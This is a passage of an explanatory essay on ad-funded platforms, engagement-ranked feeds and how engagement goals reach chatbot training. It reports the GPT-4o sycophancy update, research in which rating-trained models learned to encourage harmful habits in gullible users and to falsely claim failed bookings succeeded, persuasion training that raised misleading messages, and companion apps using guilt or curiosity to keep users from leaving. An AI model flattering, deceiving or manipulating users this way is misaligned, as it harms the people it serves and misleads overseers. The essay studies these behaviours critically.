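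Advertisers' own settings can also block educational material. During the pandemic, an executive at the industry body IAB Tech Lab said advertisers had blocked "critical and educational topics" about it, according to Rijo. GARM's low-risk level gives brands a way to accept such material, but this works only if software can distinguish a history lesson from a glorification of war.

Tumblr, a blogging network, went further and removed lawful content. As Madio and Quinn note, it banned pornography in late 2018 to keep ads away from material that wasn't brand-safe, and lost nearly 30% of its traffic. This loss illustrates what they call the eyeball effect.

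### Twitter after 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and was expected to relax its rules. GroupM, the world's biggest buyer of advertising space, soon told clients that Twitter was a high-risk place to advertise, and luxury brands such as Balenciaga paused their ads or left.

Twitter earned $4.5 billion from advertising in 2021, and X earned $1.84 billion in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, X earned $367 million, about a third of the $1.08 billion Twitter made in the same quarter of 2022, according to Techdirt's *SpaceX's Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter's Ad Business* (2026). That was slightly more than in the previous quarter but less than a year earlier, by $59 million based on Techdirt's figures or $83 million according to MediaPost's *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz* (2026).

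Content rules probably explain only part of the decline. SpaceX blamed the fall in the first half of 2026, from $870 million to $710 million, on switching to new advertising software. Musk also insulted advertisers on stage in 2023 and later sued some of them, which gave brands other reasons to stay away.

X lost two-thirds of its ad revenue but didn't return to its old approach to content moderation. Google, by contrast, had changed its policies within a day of apologising. Musk controlled X, could draw on other money and had promised looser rules. Advertisers also have less financial leverage now, because X's ads bring in only a small share of revenue at the SpaceX unit that holds it.

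X responded in August 2024 by suing the World Federation of Advertisers and several large companies, accusing them of organising an illegal boycott through GARM, which X had rejoined only weeks before. The federation closed GARM within days. It later settled the case by agreeing never to organise such an alliance again, according to *Expletive Not Deleted* (2026), a MediaPost opinion piece.

In June 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic on condition that the merged company didn't join agreements to steer ads away from publishers because of their politics. Individual clients could still choose where to advertise. A brand may leave a platform for almost any reason, but competitors who agree to leave together may be breaking competition law. Brands say that shared standards only help each of them make its own choice. X argued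 that GARM used those standards to organise a boycott.

### Why one brand's departure changes little

A single advertiser has little power over a platform that sells ads by auction. ChatGPT uses a second-price auction weighted by ad relevance, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. The winner of such an auction pays roughly what the runner-up bid. Suppose three equally relevant advertisers bid $5, $4 and $3 for a click. The first wins and pays $4. If it leaves in protest, the second wins and pays $3, so the platform loses $1 of the $4. It loses the full $4 only if all three leave.

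More than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT by October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. A local business among them might spend a few hundred dollars and judge the ads by how many customers they brought in. It could not practically organise a boycott with the others, and few of its customers would know where else its ads had appeared.

Many ad buyers care about brand safety, but fewer require it. In a survey by IAS and the polling company YouGov, 28% of US ad buyers said they would advertise in AI-generated content only if it was brand-safe, and 2% said they would not advertise in it at all, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ad exclusions give brands safeguards as targeting gaps persist*. IAS sells brand-safety checks, so it has an interest in showing that buyers worry.

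Advertisers also tend to respond to publicity. Their ads were running beside extremist videos before The Times reported it, and they left afterwards. Rajendra-Nicolucci and Zuckerman argue that ad-funded platforms answer directly only to advertisers and shareholders, so they put either group's interests ahead of users' when the two conflict. Advertisers have little reason to complain if a chatbot gradually makes a lonely person more dependent on it, because that doesn't embarrass their brands.

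### What brands can ask of a chatbot

*Building advertising for the way people use AI* describes OpenAI's brand-suitability tools, which first assess whether a conversation is suitable for any ad. Some advertisers can then add "Negative Phrases" for their own narrow requirements. An airline, for example, might want to avoid conversations about plane crashes. OpenAI is also developing trial evaluations with DoubleVerify and IAS. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the chief executive of IAS said its evaluation would test OpenAI's safeguards in a wide range of scenarios while keeping users' real conversations private.

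IAS is already sending reports to a small group of advertisers. Rijo noted in *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* (2026) that IAS hasn't explained whether it receives data from OpenAI, runs its own code or takes samples. On the web, a verification firm can read the page around an ad. In ChatGPT, it would have to read someone's private conversation, which OpenAI has promised not to share with advertisers. Brands advertising in ChatGPT therefore have to rely more on the platform's own classifier, or on tests of it, than they do when advertising on public websites.

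All of these tools control where ads appear without changing the answers. OpenAI keeps ads out of sensitive personal conversations, and its *Ad policies* (2026) also exclude conversations centred on profanity, gambling, political campaigning or contentious social issues. ChatGPT can still discuss most of these subjects, and a brand that only wants to keep its ads away from them has no reason to ask for ChatGPT to refuse them.

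A scandal like YouTube's is also harder to document with ChatGPT. In 2017, a reporter could open a public video and photograph the ad beside it. With ChatGPT, the reporter would have to have the conversation or get one from a user, and then find an ad that OpenAI's filter had failed to keep out. Even then, one screenshot would be little evidence of how often the problem occurred.

A shocking conversation could also drive brands away even if it contained no ads, because they might no longer want to be associated with the product. Bereaved families have alleged that ChatGPT encouraged their relatives to kill themselves. When The Media Leader asked about ads in such conversations, an OpenAI advertising executive said the company was "in some ways more concerned" about brand safety than advertisers were. The executive had an obvious interest in saying so, but if that is true, advertisers aren't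 the main source of pressure. Advertisers have more reason to press a company whose chatbot publishes its output in a public feed, as Grok does on X.

Separating ads from answers also reduces the risk that advertisers will suppress useful content. When YouTube withdrew ads from a history video, the creator lost income and had a reason to avoid the subject. OpenAI's policies exclude conversations centred on armed conflict from advertising, and an educational purpose doesn't automatically make a conversation eligible. A student who asks ChatGPT about the First World War may see no ad but can still get an answer.

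## What engagement-ranked feeds amplify

Keeping ads away from an offensive post doesn't remove it from the feed. On most social networks, a ranking algorithm determines how many people see it. Critics argue that these algorithms amplify divisive posts that anger people, that this raises ad revenue because angry people use the service more and see more ads, and that companies knowingly keep the amplification for that reason. Experiments support the first claim fairly well and the second only in part. They can't test the third, which depends on what executives knew or intended.

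### How a feed ranker works

In August 2026, X published the code behind its "For You" feed, including the working weights, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial guide to the code, describes what happens when someone opens the feed. X gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. For each post, a model predicts how likely this user is to take each of about sixty actions, such as liking it, replying or reporting it. X then multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

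$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$, and $w_k$ is its weight, which is negative for unwelcome actions. In a few terms, $p_k$ is instead a predicted amount, such as seconds of viewing. X then adjusts the scores, for example by taking 25% off those of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and lowering those of repeated posts by one author. Finally, it sorts the posts by score and shows the user about 35 of them.

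In the August code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who follows each release, lists a weight of −43.2 for pressing "not interested". Rare actions need large weights to affect the score. The formula uses predictions about the individual viewer and ignores how many likes or reports the post already has, so one report doesn't cancel 468 likes.

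Suppose a user has two candidate posts, both from accounts they follow. One is a photo essay about a local river. In the other, a politician mocks people who vote as the user does. If someone asked, the user would say they want more posts like the photo essay and fewer like the insult. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are X's. (X gives replies extra weight between people who follow each other, so assume that neither account follows the user back.)

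| Action | Weight | Photo essay: probability, points | Insult: probability, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20%, 0.100 | 4%, 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1%, 0.050 | 8%, 0.400 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.2%, 0.040 | 0.4%, 0.080 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1%, −0.043 | 0.4%, −0.173 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001%, −0.002 | 0.02%, −0.047 |
| **Total** | | **0.14** | **0.28** |

The insult scores about twice as high as the photo essay, mostly because the user is likely to argue with it. The user's dislike lowers the insult's score only through the small chance that they will press "not interested" or report it. If the chance of "not interested" rose from 0.4% to above 0.72%, the photo essay would rank first. But these explicit signals are harder to predict than clicks and replies because platforms see far fewer of them, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) explain in *Engagement, user satisfaction,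 and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

The platform then logs what the user does and retrains the model on it. If the user replies to the insult, the model may predict a higher chance of replies to similar posts. An increase from 8% to 12% would raise the insult's score from 0.28 to 0.48. Published code therefore shows only part of how a feed behaves. When Twitter released its code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that the models had learned from past engagement how to rank tweets, and that Twitter couldn't release those models or their data.

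Ad revenue isn't part of the sum used to rank posts. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, platforms earn money by holding people's attention, but "keep users entertained" is too general a goal for a computer to rank posts by, so engineers need something more specific to predict. X inserts ads after ranking the posts, and its software places them only beside posts it classifies as safe for brands. X can therefore profit from an insult that keeps someone scrolling, even if no ad ever appears next to it.

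The rankers have changed a lot since researchers ran most of the experiments below. In April 2023, Twitter's ranker predicted 10 kinds of engagement and gave a reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. By August 2026, a reply usually had 10 times the weight of a like, and X's adaptation of the Grok model made the predictions.

### Whether ranking amplifies anger

Milli and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023, about four months after Musk bought the company. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker had chosen for each person, and also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

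The ranked tweets were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary. Among political tweets the gap was large, at 0.75 SD. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 SD. After reading them, people felt somewhat worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD).

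Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, people slightly preferred the ranked tweets, by 0.06 SD, but they liked the ranker's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 SD. On other subjects, the ranker did about as well as the chronological feed or a little better. It chose political tweets that people wanted less, even though Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the service.

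The researchers then re-sorted each person's tweets according to what that person had asked for. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. This suggests that many people object to hostility mainly when it is aimed at their own side. The result may understate what a platform could do with a full supply of posts, because each person had only about twenty tweets to re-sort, about half of them picked by the ranker.

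The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. People often follow accounts that the ranker first showed them, and writers learn which posts spread. Both effects would make the chronological feed angrier too, so the comparison could understate the ranker's long-run influence.

More recent data from X point to replies as a possible cause. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users in September and October 2024. It compared the values each person professed, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values in posts only from accounts that person followed. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's own values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in the available posts, but −0.15 with those the ranker amplified. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

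Likes and reposts generally went to posts that matched people's values. Replies matched them much less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8% of the actions recorded, but they carry a high weight. This fits the loop in the numerical example, in which people argue with posts they dislike and then get more of them. The loop remains a hypothesis, because the data on actions came from just 149 people and Epstein and colleagues didn't test cause and effect. A mismatch in values also doesn't necessarily mean hostility, since the posts that X amplified expressed more concern for rules, tradition and public security, which many people value.

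### Whether ranked feeds change attitudes

Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found little sign that ranking makes people more hostile. Guess and colleagues (2023) compared the ranked feeds with chronological ones. Ranking increased people's use of the services and their exposure to uvcivil posts, but it had no significant effect on their feelings towards the other party, measured between two weeks and three months after the start. In a related experiment, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) showed people less content from like-minded sources on Facebook, and the time they spent there didn't change.

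These results are compatible with those from Twitter. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt right after reading a particular tweet, and that reaction may fade within an hour. The increase in uncivil posts also supports the claim about amplification. The 2020 results are mainly evidence against the fear that a few months of ranked posts make people noticeably more polarised.

Critics of the 2020 experiments object that changing some users' feeds leaves the rest of the network as it was, a problem Milli and colleagues discuss. If ranking rewards angry posts, politicians and publishers may write more of them, and those posts will also reach people with chronological feeds. Comparing individual users can't detect this change because it affects both groups.

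The other objection is that participants had already used ranked feeds for years, and switching the ranking off may not undo its effects, as Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* explains. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test this on X in 2023 because some users had chosen the chronological feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks.

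People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more, and their opinions moved to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had little effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they could still see after the ranking stopped. That would help explain why turning off Facebook's ranking changed so little. The researchers detected no change in which party people identified with.

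It is less clear that engagement ranking in general would have this effect. According to Nature Asia, X's algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and activists and demoted traditional news outlets. The cause could be what users respond to or choices the company made. Wiedemann, in *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, says earlier versions of the code directly showed a preference for Musk's own posts. Facebook and Instagram now recommend far more posts and short videos from strangers than they did in 2020.

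### Whether toxic posts bring in ad money

An experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues comes closest to testing whether harmful content is profitable. They recruited 742 people in July 2022, before Musk bought Twitter, and hid toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Their browser extension scored every post and comment with a classifier that estimates what share of people would call it toxic, which roughly means rude enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3. This removed 6.6% of the content the platforms sent and cut average toxicity by 73%. The platforms' algorithms didn't respond, because the extension hid posts only after they reached the browser.

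| Platform | Change in time per day | Change in ads seen per day |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −1.3 minutes (9%) | −2.3 (27%) |
| Twitter | No significant change | −0.5 (6%) |
| YouTube | −0.6 minutes (7%) | Not measured |

Twitter users spent about as long on the site as before, but visited it 1.4 fewer times a day. A May 2026 revision of the paper reports the same overall pattern.

In 2022, US advertisers paid about $6.72 per thousand views on Facebook and $1.74 on Twitter. At those prices, the missing ads were worth only about 1.5 cents per user per day to Facebook and a tenth of a cent to Twitter. Across 100 million people, Facebook would lose about $560 million a year if the effect on this group of heavy desktop users held for everyone.

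A cleaner feed might also persuade advertisers to pay more. To make up for the lost views, Facebook's price per ad would have to rise by about 37%, and Twitter's by about 6%. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suspect that advertisers care too little about a cleaner feed to pay that much more. Twitter's price fell from $1.75 per thousand views in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, when many brands were worried about Musk's takeover. It reached $2.23 in 2024, but X's total ad revenue stayed far below its earlier level. Even a modest brand-safety effect seems capable of raising Twitter's price by 6%.

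The experiment also didn't test hiding toxic posts from everyone on a platform. The toxicity of participants' own posts fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, so a platform-wide rule might reduce toxicity and engagement further. But people who are targets of abuse might post more. Jiménez-Durán found this in an earlier experiment with reported tweets and concluded that moderation "marginally increases advertising revenue", according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022). Neither experiment measured the effect on a whole platform.

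People whose feeds the extension had cleaned shifted part of the lost time to competitors, spending 1.8 more minutes per day on related websites, mainly other social networks such as Reddit. A platform that acts alone may therefore lose some use that it would keep if its rivals adopted the same rule.

In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues showed some participants more toxic posts than others. The participants shown more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, even though doing so took time and earned them nothing. There was some evidence that they would want more money to read hateful posts again than to read neutral ones, but swearing made no difference. The researchers conclude that people engage with toxic posts out of curiosity, and that they can engage more with a feed while benefiting less from it.

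More recent evidence complicates that conclusion. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) studied 664 users and hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit from some of them for six weeks. Those users' symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding an equal share of posts at random had no such effect.

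The strongest clue to why hiding toxic posts harmed users was a 0.34 SD rise in loneliness. Many of the hidden posts came from people the users knew, and most of the hidden political posts with a clear affiliation came from the user's own side. The harm was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion centres on topics more than on friends. So some of the engagement with toxic posts may come from users wanting to keep up with other people. The study didn't measure how toxic posts affect the people they attack, so it doesn't show that such posts are harmless.

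### Whether calmer feeds lose users

A platform can move hostile posts down the feed and show something else in their place. Field experiments suggest that this reduces engagement less than hiding the posts does. Milli and colleagues report that when Piccardi and colleagues (2025) pushed down tweets hostile to the other political side, people liked and shared posts as much as before.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on a much larger group, 9,386 adults who joined between July and October 2024. A control group kept the platform's normal ranking. Researchers designed four alternatives to reduce polarisation, for example by replacing some political posts with more varied ones, and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. The paper presents its results as showing a way to reduce polarisation without sacrificing engagement.

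Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment, covering roughly 20 million posts, that compared three feeds: one chronological, one ranked for engagement in the style of X and Meta, and one that limited the influence of extreme users. The third feed gave less weight to people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive discussion. People using it saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform just as much.

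These results make it harder to argue that a platform needs hostile content to keep its audience, though likes, shares and enjoyment aren't the same as ad revenue. A person can press "like" as often as before and still leave a few minutes earlier, having seen fewer ads. Milli and colleagues cite similar evidence from the platforms themselves. At a workshop, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to keep coming back. That might make a loss in daily minutes worth accepting, but a company that judges each change by a two-week test could miss the gain.

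All the social networks in these experiments earned most of their money from ads, so the results don show whether a network funded by subscriptions would rank posts differently. A company running such a network would also want people to return often. The findings are therefore more direct evidence about the engagement hypothesis than about the advertising hypothesis.

### What companies knew

The claim that companies knowingly keep divisive ranking for the money rests on testimony and documents. When the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed internal research in 2021, she said that a company whose goal is more engagement is "going to continue prioritizing polarizing, hateful content". Her argument is about the effects of that goal, so it would hold even if nobody at Facebook wanted them. But a company that keeps the goal after being warned can't easily claim it didn't know.

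Twitter's tests show that the company knew its ranker increased the time people spent on the platform, but not that it knew how much of the increase came from anger. Showing that would require a company to have run something like the hiding experiment on its own users and then rejected the cleaner feed because it earned less.

X's recent changes are hard to interpret. According to Mick, by early December 2026 the code contained a 70% cut for certain posts from strangers that X's engineers call "negativity", but X had left it switched off. It would apply to posts with many reposts relative to likes, or with unusually many link clicks. It could therefore also demote breaking news, which is one innocent reason not to use it.

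Over the same months, X strengthened the penalty for "not interested" from −43.2 to −55.72. It also began labelling posts that solicit replies, and according to its documentation, the ranking ignores predicted replies to those posts. Mick couldn't confirm that this rule was in force. In the numerical example, ignoring predicted replies would lower the score of a post with the insult's probabilities from 0.28 to −0.12. But an insult that provokes an argument without asking for replies might not get the label, and in that case it would still rank above the photo essay.

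## How engagement goals reach a chatbot's training and design

A chatbot company can use ratings, clicks and return visits to change the model that writes the answers, whereas a feed ranker can only use this sort of data to choose among existing posts. The data can affect how the company trains the model, which version it releases, and what instructions and features it adds afterwards.

### How ratings become a reward

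Developers refine a model's behaviour with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score usually combines several signals. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's published rules for the model, and whether users like the answer.

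Suppose a user wants to put their savings into a weak business idea. An answer that points out the problems scores 0.9 on the company's own grading and 0.5 on predicted user ratings. An answer that praises the idea scores 0.6 and 0.9. If $u$ is the weight on user ratings, the totals are

$$\text{honest} = 0.9 - 0.4u \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.6 + 0.3u$$

With these invented numbers, training favours the honest answer until $u$ passes about 0.43, then favours praise. The company can weaken the model's trained tendency to correct people without deleting any rule against flattery.

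### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this happened to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update on April 24 and 25, 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

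The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company required before a release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly concerned users with malicious aims. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results. Such tests track ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

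The A/B test was a poor check on this change. If a company trains a model to earn thumbs-ups and then counts thumbs-ups to decide whether to release it, whatever the training produced will tend to pass. A/B tests can also introduce engagement goals that were absent from training. A company that builds ten versions and releases the one that brings the most people back is selecting for return visits, even if it never rewarded the model for them in training. This can weaken the safeguard of having staff review a model before release, because the company may give a favourable test result more weight than their doubts.

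By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that GPT‑4o wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B test results looked good.

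ChatGPT carried no ads until February 2026, so advertising revenue can't explain the episode. The episode is better evidence that a company can damage a safeguard by pursuing user approval. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used or the A/B test results, and its early assessment doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company cared more about whether people did what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. The company introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it also said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which is also a measure of engagement. OpenAI reasoned that people come back to a useful product and eventually subscribe. Now that the free tier has ads, a returning user can bring in money without subscribing.

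People can also return to something that does them little good. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of social chatbots and found that sustained, intensive use was associated with lower well-being later, even after accounting for how people felt at the start. The association was small, and other factors could explain it.

### Models that learn whom to flatter

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is trained mainly on user ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers then trained the model to make well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and repeated the cycle with the updated model.

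Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy-style chats with users who wanted support for a bad habit, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. In another setting, its ticket-booking tool failed, and users couldn't see the failure. Admitting the error usually led to a bad rating, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and gave nearly everyone else proper advice, because this targeting gets the most reward. If 98 of 100 users approve of good advice and two approve only of encouragement, advising everyone well gets 98 approvals and encouraging everyone gets two, while a model that can tell the groups apart can get all 100. In the main experiment, the users' background descriptions hinted at who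 was gullible or dependent, but the targeting also appeared without that hint.

Common remedies helped less than the researchers expected. Making standard safety examples up to 75% of the training data barely reduced the harm in the therapy chats. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped giving false confirmations and learned to talk people out of booking instead. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed, and they showed no difference when only 2% of users were susceptible. A company that checks only average behaviour could therefore miss harm to a small group.

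Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. But Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harm, and they did not test the models with real people. The models are also old. The experiment shows that a model trained on ratings can learn to pick out vulnerable users, but not how often this happens in products whose developers combine ratings with other rewards.

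*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a chatbot trained on real people's behaviour. The training rewarded signs of therapeutic progress alongside signs of a continuing relationship, so that retention alone earned no reward. The researchers screened the model for attempts to game the reward and would have stopped the A/B test if distress or complaints had risen. They acknowledge that the same method would work for a company that wanted only engagement.

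### Whether people's ratings favour flattery

Researchers disagree about how much ordinary human ratings contribute to sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), examined three public datasets in which people chose between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points among paid crowdworkers, 8.6 on the public site Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Much of this preference appeared when the user was right.

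The exceptions matter more for products. When users made mistaken claims about morality or their relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Chatbot Arena collects votes from ordinary users of an open site, so it is probably the closest of these datasets to a thumbs-up button. If so, a company that replaces careful annotators with ratings from its own users may be training its chatbot to flatter them more.

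*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) looked for the point in training where sycophancy appears, using three tests on saved versions of three open models. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

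Preference training usually relies on a learned reward that predicts which responses people will choose. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if this reward favours agreement, training on it amplifies that bias. The paper measured the bias across several models and datasets and found that it predicted the direction in which behaviour would change.

The two findings are compatible, since preference training could raise or lower sycophancy depending on the data, and Yang and colleagues saw it do both. Their results mean that deleting user ratings wouldn't remove most of the sycophancy. But they studied open models with published training recipes, so the results are weaker evidence about a company that keeps training its model on live ratings from a popular app.

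### Training for sales, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages and picked one. One method trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred. A second, called text feedback, also trained them to predict the audience's comments.

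The table gives results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's score above 50% in head-to-head contests with its original version. The last column shows the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misleading.

| Task | Model | Gain with audience | Misleading messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
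| Elections | Llama | +4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Two of the paper's best-known figures, a 6.3% gain in sales and a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, appear together in its abstract but come from different training methods. The method that produced the 14% rise increased sales by 5.9 points. The 14% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The abstract's election figures also combine results from two models.

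Harm rose in most cases, but larger gains in success didn't reliably bring more of it. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4% while its sales barely changed. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. So there wasn't always a trade-off between honesty and success. Misleading messages increased even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. This is more worrying for safeguards because it shows that training can weaken an instruction that stays unchanged in the prompt.

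El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. This supports using simulated customers, although none of these people had to buy anything.

### Personas and goodbyes

A company can also write a character into the system prompt, as xAI does for Grok's companions and Meta does for its AI characters. An instruction to play a devoted partner may conflict with the model's training to say it is a machine or with a rule against encouraging dependence.

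Such behaviour tends to occur in long conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Chats also lasted longer after a chatbot misrepresented its sentience. Romance may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a chat may be more likely to start a romance.

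*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations with each of six companion apps, and said goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers then checked each reply for emotional manipulation, such as guilt, pressure to answer or a hint that the user would miss something.

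| App | Carried ads | Manipulative goodbyes |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | 31% |
| Character.ai | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0% |

The average was 37.4% without Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation. The two apps with the highest rates carried ads, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. With so few apps, the audit can't show that ads made a difference. It also doesn't show whether the companies wanted this behaviour. Users write many of Character.ai's characters, for instance, and a model may imitate clinginess from fiction.

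De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the lines keep people chatting by having 1,161 American adults talk with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those who got a line that played on curiosity, "before you go, I want to say one more thing," stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Guilt-laden and controlling replies also kept people longer, but not by as much. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity line had a similar effect whether they had chatted for 5 minutes or 15.

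Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger at the chatbot rather than enjoyment, and many replied out of politeness while repeating that they had to go. The researchers had told these paid volunteers to say goodbye, so the effect may be smaller on people who actually need to leave.

### Memory, follow-up questions and notifications

Memory lets a chatbot use what it knows about a person, which makes the chatbot more useful and harder to leave for a rival. It can also make the model less likely to disagree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message from that user that invited agreement. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Someone else's profile had little effect, which suggests that the models were responding to the match between the person and the message.

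The rate rose in all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The effect shrank when a long unrelated conversation separated the profile from the message. OpenAI was more cautious in its account of the GPT-4o episode, saying it found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

A follow-up question can help a chatbot understand what someone needs. But a question, or a promise of "one more thing", can also prolong the conversation if the chatbot holds back information to get another reply. Notifications can draw people back after they have closed the app. Both tactics can weaken safeguards that limit use. A break reminder, for example, does little good if the app invites the user back ten minutes later.

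### How sycophantic recent models are

Scores depend heavily on the test. Without any profile, the models in Meta's study agreed inappropriately between 0.2% and 48% of the time. The newest were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others, and these three have since had successors. Models agreed inappropriately most often with people who seemed closed to disagreement, at 34% on average, compared with 14% for people who seemed open to it.

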